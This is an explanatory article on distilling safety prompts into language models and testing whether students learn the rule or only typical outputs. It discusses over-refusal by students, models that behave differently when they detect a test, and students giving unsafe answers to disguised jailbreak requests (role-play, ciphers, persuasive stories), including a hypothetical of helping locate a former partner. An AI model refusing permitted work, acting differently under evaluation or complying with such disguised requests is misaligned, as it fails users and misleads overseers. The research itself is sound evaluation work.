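# Whether Distilled Safety Behavior Reproduces the Original Procedure or Only Its Typical Outputs

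## The teacher, the student and three things the student might learn

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far and on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. A developer who wants safer answers can therefore change the weights through training, or change the text with a safety procedure, which is extra text that the model reads or writes at run time, for each user request.

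The simplest safety procedure is a safety prompt. The developer puts instructions, or a few sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant, before the user's message. The model continues the whole text, so the instructions shape its answer. A more elaborate procedure gives the model a written policy and has it reason about the request before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that use this procedure to classify content. They take a policy and a piece of content, and output a verdict and the reasoning that led to it. Researchers call this reasoning text a chain of thought. A specification, or spec, is a document that states how a model should behave.

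Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pointed out that a prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can read at once, and that it uses compute and memory whenever the model runs. Reasoning uses more compute still. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

A developer can avoid much of this by training a model to behave as though the procedure were still running. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) calls safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization" because they otherwise have to stay in place for as long as the model is in use. Training makes the policy less flexible, since a developer can rewrite a prompt overnight but needs another round of training to change the weights. It is also unclear how much of the procedure the model learns.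 It might apply the same rule, or it might only produce the sort of answer that the rule usually led to.

### A rule about finding people

Suppose a policy forbids the model to help anyone locate a private person, and permits help with finding businesses and public offices. The example is invented but has a real counterpart in the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave. Under the version of October 2025, a model should give a user the office telephone number of the mayor of Toronto and decline to give the mayor's personal one. It should decline to compile the home addresses of a company's employees. Asked for estate agents in Plano, Texas, it should list them with their contact details, and the document marks a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation, although the agents are individuals too. (OpenAI has since reorganised the document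 around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, so the wording here is that of 2025.)

No single word separates the forbidden requests from the permitted ones. "Address", "phone number" and people's names appear in both, so the model has to infer whom the user is trying to find and in what capacity.

### From the teacher's answers to the student's weights

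Distillation means training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Here the teacher is whichever model runs the safety procedure, and the student works without the procedure or with less of it. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) breaks distillation into parts that apply easily to the example.

1. The developer collects requests. They can come from a pool of existing text, from a simple program that generates them, or from a language model.
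2. The teacher answers each request with the policy in front of it. Asked for the home address of one Maria Keller, it reads the policy, reasons that Keller is a private person, and declines.
3. The developer deletes the policy and, in many versions of the method, the reasoning as well. What remains is the question about Keller and a short refusal.
4. The student trains on what remains: it reads the question alone and learns to produce the refusal.

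The teacher and student can start as the same network. In older forms of distillation, a large model usually taught a small one, and what the student learned came from the difference in their weights. In context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced with a prompt made of sample conversations, the two start out identical and differ only in their input. How much the developer deletes in step 3 also varies. The method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), for instance, removes the policy text but keeps the reasoning that refers to it.

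The simplest way to carry out step 4 is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce fixed example responses. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the response more probable given the tokens before it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that the examples can come from a teacher model as well as from people. SFT on one sampled response per request loses information about how close the teacher's decision was. If the teacher would decline a borderline request seven times in ten, the student is trained on either a refusal or a helpful answer. For this reason, Snell and colleagues train the student on the teacher's probabilities for each token.

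Matching probabilities requires a measure of mismatch, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs x, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all the outputs. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely. Say the teacher declines a request with probability 0.9 and helps with probability 0.1, while the student is at 0.5 for each. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Put the student first and the teacher second and it comes to about 0.51, so the order matters.

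Askell and colleagues wrote the loss for context distillation, the number that training tries to make small, as

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ pθ(X) ).

- θ stands for the student's weights, the only thing in the formula that training changes.
- p₀ is the model as it was at the start. It stays frozen and serves as the teacher.
- C is the context, a fixed text such as the safety prompt. The upright bar before it reads "given".
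- X is a piece of text from a large corpus, for example the text on which the model first trained.
- p₀(X|C) is the probability distribution that the teacher assigns to such text when C stands in front of it.
- pθ(X) is the distribution that the student assigns to the same text with nothing in front of it.

In practice, the teacher and student are compared token by token. To save memory, Askell and colleagues stored only the teacher's 50 most probable next tokens at each position and grouped all the others into a fifty-first category. Charakorn and colleagues write the loss in a form closer to how people use a chatbot, splitting X into a user's query x and a response y. The teacher's distribution over y depends on x and C, while the student's depends only on x.

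Only the teacher is given C. The student can bring the loss to zero by matching the teacher's probabilities on the training texts, whether or not anything resembling C ends up in its weights. Training directly on the words of C would produce a different result. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next, while a model trained on the list gets better at predicting lists of that kind but has no particular tendency to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

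There remains the choice of who writes the responses. In off-policy training, another model wrote them or someone prepared them in advance. In on-policy training the student writes its own response during training, without the safety prompt, and the teacher, which does have the prompt in front of it, supplies its own probabilities at every token for comparison. ("Policy" in these two terms is a word from reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing outputs. It has nothing to do with a safety policy.)

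The distinction matters because off-policy training can lead to what Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, call exposure bias. An off-policy student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, and an early odd phrase can leave it in the middle of a text unlike any it trained on. The two kinds of training also tend to use opposite orders of the KL divergence. Off-policy training usually puts the teacher first, which penalizes the student for leaving out anything the teacher might have written, so the student spreads its probability widely. On-policy training tends to put the student first, which penalizes the student for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability, so the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026)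 lists the developers of the Chinese model families Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among those now using on-policy distillation.

### Three students

Suppose a developer has distilled the rule about finding people into a student, and the student does well on requests like those in its training set. At least three things could explain that success.

The student may have learned the rule, in which case it declines when the user wants to locate a private person and helps when the user wants a business or a public office, however the user phrases the question. It may instead have learned a surface pattern. Most of the refusals in its training set followed a question containing a personal name and the word "address", and in that case the student declines when a question contains both. Or it may have learned a broader habit of refusing, in which case it declines any request for an individual's whereabouts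 or contact details, whatever the purpose. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for refusing a request that the rule permits.

The three behave alike on ordinary requests. Each declines to give Maria Keller's home address but gives the address of the passport office in Leeds, a request that involves no individual.

Now a user asks for the address of Jonas Weber, a sole trader who repairs violins at home and advertises the address so that customers can bring him their instruments. The student that learned the rule gives the address, because the user is looking for a business. The pattern-matching student sees a personal name beside the word "address" and declines. The over-refusing student also declines, because Weber is an individual. If the user had asked where Weber does his repairs, the pattern-matching student would have helped, and an observer might have thought it had learned the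 rule.

Another user writes that his former partner moved out in March and will not tell him where she lives. He attaches six photographs taken from her new balcony and asks which building it is. The message contains neither her name nor the word "address". The student that learned the rule and the over-refusing student both decline. The pattern-matching student tries to identify the building from the photographs.

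| Request | Learned the rule | Copied a surface pattern | Refuses too broadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address of a private person | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Address of a passport office | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Address of a sole trader who works from home | Helps | Declines | Declines |
| Building in a former partner's photographs | Declines | Helps | Declines |

A real student may well be a mixture of these types. It might learn the rule fairly well for home addresses but little more than a keyword habit for telephone numbers. The teacher can also be wrong, and if it misapplies its policy and refuses Weber's customers, a perfectly faithful student will refuse them too.

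### Why one training set can fit all three

Suppose the training set has a thousand requests, half for the home addresses of named private people and half for the addresses of shops and offices. All three students decline every request about a private person and help with every request about a shop or an office. If their probabilities also agree, the loss is the same for all three, and the training data doesn't favour any of them. The outcome then depends on other factors, such as what earlier training has put into the model's weights and which solution the optimisation reaches first.

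The deletion in step 3 makes this worse, because the policy was the only text that stated the distinction outright. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in ordinary safety classifiers, which never see the policy behind their training labels and have to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. In its account of deliberative alignment, OpenAI argues that a model trained this way must "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", and blames this for badly placed boundaries between what models refuse and what they answer. OpenAI is arguing for its own alternative, but the reasoning holds for any method that shows the student answers without reasons.

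A shortcut can also depend on something other than the wording of the request. Snell and colleagues describe a student that should judge the sentiment of a text when it sees the label "[0]", and say whether the text is about sport when it sees "[1]". If every "[0]" comes with a film review and every "[1]" with a news article, the student can ignore the labels and go by the type of text. Including reviews and articles under both labels would remove the shortcut, because the type of text would no longer predict the task. The equivalent in the privacy example would be a training set with many named people whom the rule allows users to find, and many harmful requests in unusual words.

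Developers do not get such a set by default. Charakorn and colleagues note that the queries for context distillation typically come from a language model instructed to write questions relevant to the context. A model asked for questions about a privacy rule will probably write many about home addresses and few about violin repairers. The proportion of refusals also matters. If 950 of the thousand requests should be refused, a student that declines everything agrees with the teacher 95% of the time, and only the remaining 50 requests show that the rule permits anything.

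Better training signals help only in part. The teacher's full probabilities carry more information than its sampled answers because they show which cases were close, but they add little on a thousand easy requests where the teacher is nearly certain every time. In on-policy training the student writes the responses, but the requests stay the same, so a student that never sees a request about a sole trader gets no correction on such requests. The developer can add a few dozen about plumbers and piano teachers. Training on these would penalize a student that refuses them all, but not one that has learned to help whenever a request mentions a trade. That student would also help a user find out where the plumber who testified against the user's brother lives.

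## How to test whether the student learned the rule

The three students in the privacy example differ only on requests like the one for the violin repairer's address, so a test has to include such requests and count them separately. The basic measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the student makes the same decision as the teacher. For a set of n prompts, where T(x) is the teacher's decision on prompt x (to refuse or to help) and S(x) is the student's,

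fidelity = (number of prompts where S(x) = T(x)) / n.

Fidelity depends on the set of prompts used to measure it. The pattern-matching student's fidelity is 100% on prompts about private home addresses and passport offices, and zero on prompts about sole traders and balcony photographs.

### Excess refusals and missed refusals

Disagreement can go in two directions. An excess refusal is a prompt that the teacher answered and the student refuses. A missed refusal is a prompt that the teacher refused and the student answers. Each needs its own denominator:

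excess-refusal rate = excess refusals / prompts the teacher answered

missed-refusal rate = missed refusals / prompts the teacher refused.

A developer might accept turning many customers away from Jonas Weber's workshop to prevent one missed refusal that may let a man find out where his former partner lives. To make that choice, the developer needs counts of both excess and missed refusals.

The excess-refusal and missed-refusal rates can differ greatly. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, trained a small Qwen3 model on-policy against a larger one and then gave both models harmless requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The teacher refused 17.5% of them. Under one training objective, which scores whole responses instead of one token at a time, the student refused nearly all of them. Its excess-refusal rate was therefore close to 100% and its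 missed-refusal rate close to zero. On a test with only harmful requests, the same student could have looked like a faithful copy of the teacher.

An average over many easy prompts can also hide the difference between a good student and a bad one. Suppose a test has 9,800 ordinary prompts and 200 edge cases. Student A agrees with the teacher on 99% of the ordinary prompts and 50% of the edge cases, while Student B agrees on 98% of both. Both students' overall agreement is about 98%.

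| Prompts on which student and teacher agree | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ordinary prompts | 9,702 (99%) | 9,604 (98%) |
| 200 edge cases | 100 (50%) | 196 (98%) |
| All 10,000 | 9,802 (98.02%) | 9,800 (98.00%) |

Student A leads by two prompts overall. That lead is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error of a 98% score on 10,000 prompts is about 0.14 percentage points, seven times the gap. On the edge cases, the gap is 48 points, and the standard errors are about 3.5 points for A and 1 point for B. The 200 edge-case prompts are therefore enough to tell the students apart, as long as the developer reports their results separately.

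Student A's 50% agreement still has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the teacher answers the 100 edge cases that resemble Weber's and refuses the 100 that resemble the balcony photographs. A student that refuses everything agrees with the teacher on 100 of the 200, with an excess-refusal rate of 100% and no missed refusals. A student that decides by coin toss also agrees on about 100, but both of its error rates are near 50%. It also refuses about as many prompts as the teacher, so comparing their refusal rates would not reveal the difference.

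### What a perfect training loss leaves open

All three students in the privacy example could fit the same training set because the loss counts only the training prompts. For 200 edge cases outside the training set, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible combinations of refusing and helping, all compatible with a training loss of zero. Some combinations are far more likely than others because a network tends to treat similar requests alike, but the loss does not measure that, so the developer has to test the student on new prompts.

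### Good scores with poor agreement

Researchers long judged distillation mainly by how well the student did its task. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) asked separately whether the student did what its teacher did. Working mostly with image classifiers, they measured how often the two models' first choices matched and the KL divergence between their predictions. In the main experiments, the students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, so the true labels could not make them differ from the teacher.

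Copying worked on an easy task. A small network learned to read handwritten digits from 200 examples and got about 85% of new ones right. An identical network, trained on the first network's predictions for a much larger set of images, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images.

A harder task gave a different result. The teacher was a ResNet-56, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The student had the same architecture, so it could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. But the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly. When the researchers used a teacher made of five networks and tried various ways of altering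 the training images, the best agreement was 86%.

The same thing happened with text. On a task of judging whether film reviews were favourable, the teacher was right 79.4% of the time and the student 80.4%, but they agreed on only 86.5% of the reviews. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen a slight improvement and missed the disagreement.

Agreement figures need a baseline too, because two accurate models often agree even when neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues consider three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. As a control, they trained a second student in the same way but with a different teacher. It often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did.

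Optimisation was part of the problem. With the heaviest image alterations, a student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 60% of its training images. For a smaller network, lengthening the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement on the training data only from 79% to 83%. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the student closer to the teacher, by mixing 37.5% of the teacher's final weights into the student's random starting weights. With 25% or less, the student got stuck below that level.

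That last result limits how far the figures apply to safety prompts. In context distillation the student usually starts with all of the teacher's weights, so the optimisation may well be easier. On the other hand, Stanton and colleagues knew that the teacher's own weights would reproduce the teacher exactly, whereas nobody knows of weights that would do the same for a model that must act as if it had read a prompt. We can therefore infer little about a distilled safety prompt from the 80% figure, but we still need to measure fidelity separately from performance.

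### Later work, including language models

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that no student agreed with its teacher 100% of the time, although on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation.

A larger study casts doubt on performance gains as evidence that a student has copied its teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text, using very small language models for the text. They compared each distilled student with two controls. One was trained without a teacher, from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. The other was distilled from a sham teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability. The sham teacher often produced the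 most accurate student.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately on the teacher's correct and incorrect predictions. When students came to resemble their teachers substantially, they picked up the teacher's errors more than its correct answers. In one image experiment, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's mistakes by about 12 percentage points over the best control, far more than it raised agreement on the correct predictions. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, similarly found that in all 30 teacher–student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher.

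Mistakes that the student shares with the teacher are useful evidence of where the student's safety behavior came from. A student can learn from many sources not to give out Maria Keller's home address. But if the teacher oddly refuses requests about piano tuners but not about plumbers, and the student does the same, the student very probably learned this from the teacher.

The main evidence for larger language models comes from Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025). *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* distilled models of up to 14 billion weights into students of 0.5 to 7 billion, and tested the students on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The smallest students improved by about 10% on average on mathematics. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, agreement with the teacher's final answers reached 94.5%, but the better students tended to agree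 with their teachers less (rank correlation −0.63). The correlation was weak on most other tasks.

None of these tasks involved refusals, but Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. They argue that a student can match its teacher on general measures of language ability and still differ on truthfulness and ethics, because rare behaviour gets less supervision than common behaviour and a small student may favour whatever dominates the training data. Edge cases in a safety policy are also rare, making up 2% of the prompts in the worked example.

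### Matching the behaviour or the procedure

A student that agreed with its teacher on all 10,000 prompts, including the edge cases, might still reach its decisions differently. The teacher might work out whom the user wants to find and in what capacity, while the student might copy its decision from the most similar of thousands of remembered examples. Similarly, two programs can sort every list correctly by different methods, and comparing their outputs would not reveal which method either uses.

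Researchers have tried to compare more than the final answers. Ramesh and colleagues compared the wording of the students' written reasoning with that of the teachers, and found that the overlap had almost no relation to how well the students did. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (2026) measures how the predicted next token changes from layer to layer, separately from agreement in the final output. Greater similarity inside the network does not necessarily make the outputs agree more. When Stanton and colleagues started teacher and student from the same random weights, the two networks' internal activity was slightly more alike than with different starting weights, but their outputs agreed no more often (77.1% of the time, against 77.2%).

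For a developer, the student's behaviour matters more than its procedure. Distillation is meant to avoid running the original procedure, so a student that makes the same decisions with less computation on everything users send is a success. The procedure still matters because no test covers everything users send. A student that applies the rule should handle a kind of request that nobody thought to test, whereas one that relies on remembered examples may fail there. Similar reasoning text or internal activity can make it more plausible that the student applies the rule, but neither proves it, and a broad test of behaviour is better evidence than either.

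The developer ultimately wants the student to apply the rule correctly, and fidelity to the teacher is only a proxy for that. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that its developers had deliberately pushed towards refusal. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, while the student, like the original model, did not refuse excessively, so low fidelity on those prompts was the desired result. People therefore need to label at least the edge cases according to the policy itself, to show whether the student or the teacher is wrong when they disagree.

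### The comparison to run

A sound test puts the same prompts to a model in four conditions, with the same sampling settings throughout.

| Condition | Weights | Safety procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Before distillation | Absent |
| Teacher | Before distillation | Present |
| Student | After distillation | Absent |
| Student with the procedure restored | After distillation | Present |

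The untrained model shows where the procedure makes a difference. Suppose it already agrees with the teacher on 900 of 1,000 prompts. A student that learned nothing would then have a fidelity of 90%. If the trained student agrees with the teacher on 880 of those 900 prompts and on 60 of the remaining 100, its overall fidelity is 94%, only four percentage points higher. But it has learned 60% of the changes that the procedure makes, and it now disagrees with the teacher on 20 prompts where the untrained model agreed. The fourth condition shows whether the procedure still changes the student's decisions.

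The prompts need to include enough edge cases that the rule permits and enough that it forbids. Existing over-refusal test sets can supply some of the permitted cases. The prompts should also resemble real requests, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

The developer should sample the teacher twice on every prompt, because the teacher does not always agree with itself. If it refuses a prompt with probability p, two independent samples agree with probability

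p² + (1 − p)².

For a teacher that declines seven times in ten, this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. A student with exactly the same probabilities would also agree with a single sample from the teacher 58% of the time. That figure is the ceiling for a perfect copy, and student A's 50% on edge cases would look much less bad against it than against a ceiling of 97%. (A student that always refused this prompt would score 70%. It would beat the ceiling by being more consistent than the teacher, so where the teacher wavers it is better to draw many samples from both and compare how often each refuses.)

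In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single response matched the verdict from all the samples 92.5% of the time. Verdicts were least stable where the rule was least clear. They were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text and for none of the requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 of the latter. The ceiling is therefore likely to be lowest on edge cases, and the developer has to calculate it separately for them.

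Another control, borrowed from Stanton and colleagues, would be to train a second student on the same prompts, using a teacher with a different safety policy. If the second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement reflects general caution rather than the particular rule.

### Judges, small students and earlier safety training

Most studies use another language model to decide whether a response is a refusal or is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges against more than 6,600 human labels and found their accuracy on responses to adversarial prompts close to chance. The test was hard because it included only responses that a further automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response, which is more worrying for fidelity.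 On plain harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. If the student words its answers differently from the teacher, the judge may report a disagreement where both made the same decision, or miss a real one.

The two judges that Larsen compared gave the same label only 89% of the time, even on ordinary harmful prompts. An error of that size could hide the difference between a student with 94% fidelity and one with 98%. Human labels for the edge cases and for every apparent disagreement would remove much of that error.

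A smaller student creates a different problem, because its failures may come from its size rather than its training examples. Researchers disagree about how much size matters. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, call the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental cause of failed distillation in language models. In Stanton and colleagues' image experiments, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The simplest way to avoid the question is to use the same network for teacher and student.

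Students that have already had safety training are harder to interpret, because they would refuse many harmful prompts without any distillation. Some of their failures may also predate distillation. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six such students on the safety reasoning of larger models. They found that a student's token probabilities were closer to those of its pre-distillation version when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Without comparing the student to that earlier version, a developer could not tell whether an unsafe behavior was left over from it or learned from the teacher.

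### What published comparisons leave out

Studies of safety distillation usually report average rates for each model. They seldom report whether the student and teacher agree on each prompt, how often the teacher agrees with itself, or the results with the procedure restored. In their main results, Pathmanathan and Huang measure the teachers on the training prompts and the students on three other test sets, so the teachers' and students' figures are not directly comparable.

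Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a full comparison in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They ran the teacher (OpenAI's o1-mini) and the students, before and after distillation, on the same 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, and checked their automated judge against human judgments on a sample of 300. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. One student, Qwen3-8B, gave unsafe answers to 5.7% before distillation and 8.3% afterwards.

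The student became less safe by this measure, but the averages don't show whether it became less like its teacher. Before distillation, the two could have disagreed on anywhere from 2.6% of the prompts, if the student failed wherever the teacher did, to 8.8%, if they never failed on the same prompt. Afterwards, the range was 5.2% to 11.4%. Because the ranges overlap, the student's decisions may have moved closer to the teacher's or further from them. Zhang and colleagues could settle this by comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt, since both saw the same prompts.

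## Training on the teacher's answers alone

The plainest training set for a student holds requests and the teacher's final answers, with the policy and any reasoning deleted.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

Context distillation began with a prompt that stated no rules. Askell and colleagues used 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in these conversations, but models given the prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour.

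The researchers distilled the prompt using passages of text, half from general pretraining material and half from questions and answers on the Stack Exchange websites. The teacher was their largest model, with 52 billion weights, and the students were models of up to that size.

In one of their tests, each model continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the results for toxicity. On the non-toxic openings, the distilled models scored about the same as the prompted ones. On the toxic openings, the two scored similarly from about 12 billion weights upwards. Both scored lower than the plain model, but the comparison favored them because the researchers had asked them for a non-toxic ending and had given the plain model only the opening.

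The distilled models also did about as well as the prompted ones on many, but not all, of the other evaluations. When paid raters talked to a distilled and a prompted model at once and chose the more helpful and honest response, they preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. They preferred the model with the full prompt over one whose prompt had only one conversation by a similar margin. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something.

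None of these averages measures fidelity. The prompt was also easy to copy because it set a style, which shows in nearly every sentence the teacher writes. The exceptions to a privacy rule are harder to copy because they show only when someone asks about a person like Jonas Weber, the violin repairer.

### Three students of o1-mini

Zhang and colleagues tried to teach three smaller models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and the smaller models became less safe. They gave o1-mini 28,190 prompts in ten languages, covering 14 kinds of harm, and kept only its final answers. They then trained the smaller models on these prompt-answer pairs using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. They tested the models on a separate set of harmful prompts, to which o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the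 time.

| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Range over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 18.8% to 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.2% to 8.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 11.7% to 13.9% |

The increases are statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, whose other three runs all ended slightly below the starting rate. In those three runs, however, Llama gave fewer safe answers than before and more garbled or irrelevant ones.

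Student size and the use of LoRA don't explain the result. Gemma still ended at 19.8% when all its weights were trained rather than using LoRA. Among larger students, Llama-2-13B rose from 3.2% to 11.6%, Gemma-3-12B from 4.8% to 11.6%, and Qwen3-14B from 6.9% to 7.7%.

The training prompts used only four of the ten test languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali). Zhang and colleagues look most closely at two of the others, Swahili and Javanese, which have little text for models to learn from. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid (garbled or missing the question). Training reduced its invalid answers by about 10%, and its unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Qwen had therefore seemed safe in Swahili partly because it often couldn't write a valid answer. Llama's unsafe rate instead fell by about 3% in both languages, and in Javanese its invalid answers halved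 while its safe answers rose by 77%.

All three students had already had safety training from their developers, so the experiment shows how training on o1-mini's answers changes existing safety habits. Further training can damage those habits even when it is unrelated to safety. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless data made safety-trained students less safe. The main cause was the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's begins. Using the template in the student's training consistently reduced safety, while using it only for the teacher did little harm. Some of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' students may therefore have had little to do with what o1-mini wrote. Training another student on o1-mini's answers to harmless questions would show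 how much.

### Answers close to the boundary

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes: nuanced answers in the training data, amplification of the teacher's mistakes, and catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier abilities.

O1-mini's nuanced answers are the most relevant to whether a student learns a rule. Many of the prompts touched on contentious history or role-play, and o1-mini often discussed the subject while avoiding harm instead of refusing. A language model judge classed 33.1% of the answers as "boundary" cases of this kind, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither.

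In one example, the student copied the form of such an answer but not its judgment. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment, then concluded that nobody could separate these policies from the regime's crimes. The trained Gemma student opened in the same measured tone, but went on to list ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism, though it called this racist.

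When Zhang and colleagues retrained the students on simple refusals alone, the unsafe rate fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both lower than before any distillation. Gemma's rate was 12.0%, still more than twice its starting rate. This seems to be good evidence that the boundary answers made the students less safe, though some of the improvement may come from the new training set also leaving out the 9.7% of answers classed as neither, which include any in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request.

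The test also contained only harmful prompts, so it cannot tell a safer student from a blunter one, and a training set of nothing but simple refusals is a good way to produce the blunter kind. (Meta had earlier reported false refusals when it distilled a safety prompt into Llama 2.)

The evidence for the other two causes is weaker. O1-mini's mistakes cannot directly account for much of Gemma's decline, because on at least 18.5% of the test prompts Gemma failed and o1-mini had answered safely. For amplification to be the cause, a small number of bad training answers would have had to make Gemma unsafe on many other requests. As evidence of forgetting, Zhang and colleagues point to school mathematics, where Llama's score fell from 70% to 63%, Gemma's from 61% to 53% and Qwen's from 92% to 87%. But the students trained on simple refusals had about as large a drop in mathematics, and two of them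 became safer. The loss of safety was therefore at least partly separate from the loss of general ability.

### Refusals as a shortcut

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, started from base models, which have learned only to predict text, so that earlier safety training would not complicate the results. They trained Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal from GPT-4o, and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then tested the students on plain harmful requests and on harmful requests disguised by role-play, a pretended cipher, the past tense or a persuasive story.

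The 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of the plain requests and to between 45.5% and 92% of the disguised ones. More training data of the same kind did not reliably reduce unsafe answers. Compared with a version trained on a smaller dataset of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests, the model did better on plain requests and those put in the past tense, but worse on the other three disguises.

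Those figures come from the model's single most likely answer to each request. Wang and colleagues also sampled many answers per request and counted a failure only if none of them was safe. With 64 samples, the failure rate fell from 45.5% to 5% on role-play and from 92% to 32% on persuasive stories. They conclude that the model knew enough about safety to handle the disguised requests, but that training on bare refusals failed to make the model use that knowledge consistently.

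That conclusion may be too generous. If a model gives a safe answer with probability q each time, the chance of at least one safe answer in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

For q = 0.05 and N = 64, this is about 96%, so a model that refused one request in twenty at random would pass almost every time. The sampling shows that the model could still refuse disguised requests. To show that it recognised the harm, the researchers would also have to sample its answers to harmless requests in the same disguises and find fewer refusals.

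Their second piece of evidence comes from inside the network. They base it on a standard inequality about models that meet unfamiliar inputs, which they give in an informal version:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + d + λ.

Here d measures how far apart the new inputs and the training inputs lie in the model's internal representation, and λ is an error that no amount of training removes. Wang and colleagues plotted the activity in a middle layer of the refusal-trained model. Plain harmful requests clustered well apart from ordinary ones, but disguised harmful requests were mixed in with the ordinary ones, which implies a large d. This is consistent with a student that has learned what harmful requests usually look like. However, the inequality only sets an upper limit on the error, so a large d allows for failures but doesn't prove that the distance caused them.

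The most useful comparison used a second student trained on different data. The researchers prepended written guidelines to the same harmful requests and had GPT-4o reason step by step before refusing. They discarded responses that ignored the guidelines or failed to refuse. Then they removed the guidelines and trained the second student on both the reasoning and the refusals.

| Unsafe answers, 8-billion model | Trained on refusals | The same, best of 64 | Trained on reasoning and refusals |
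|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive story | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

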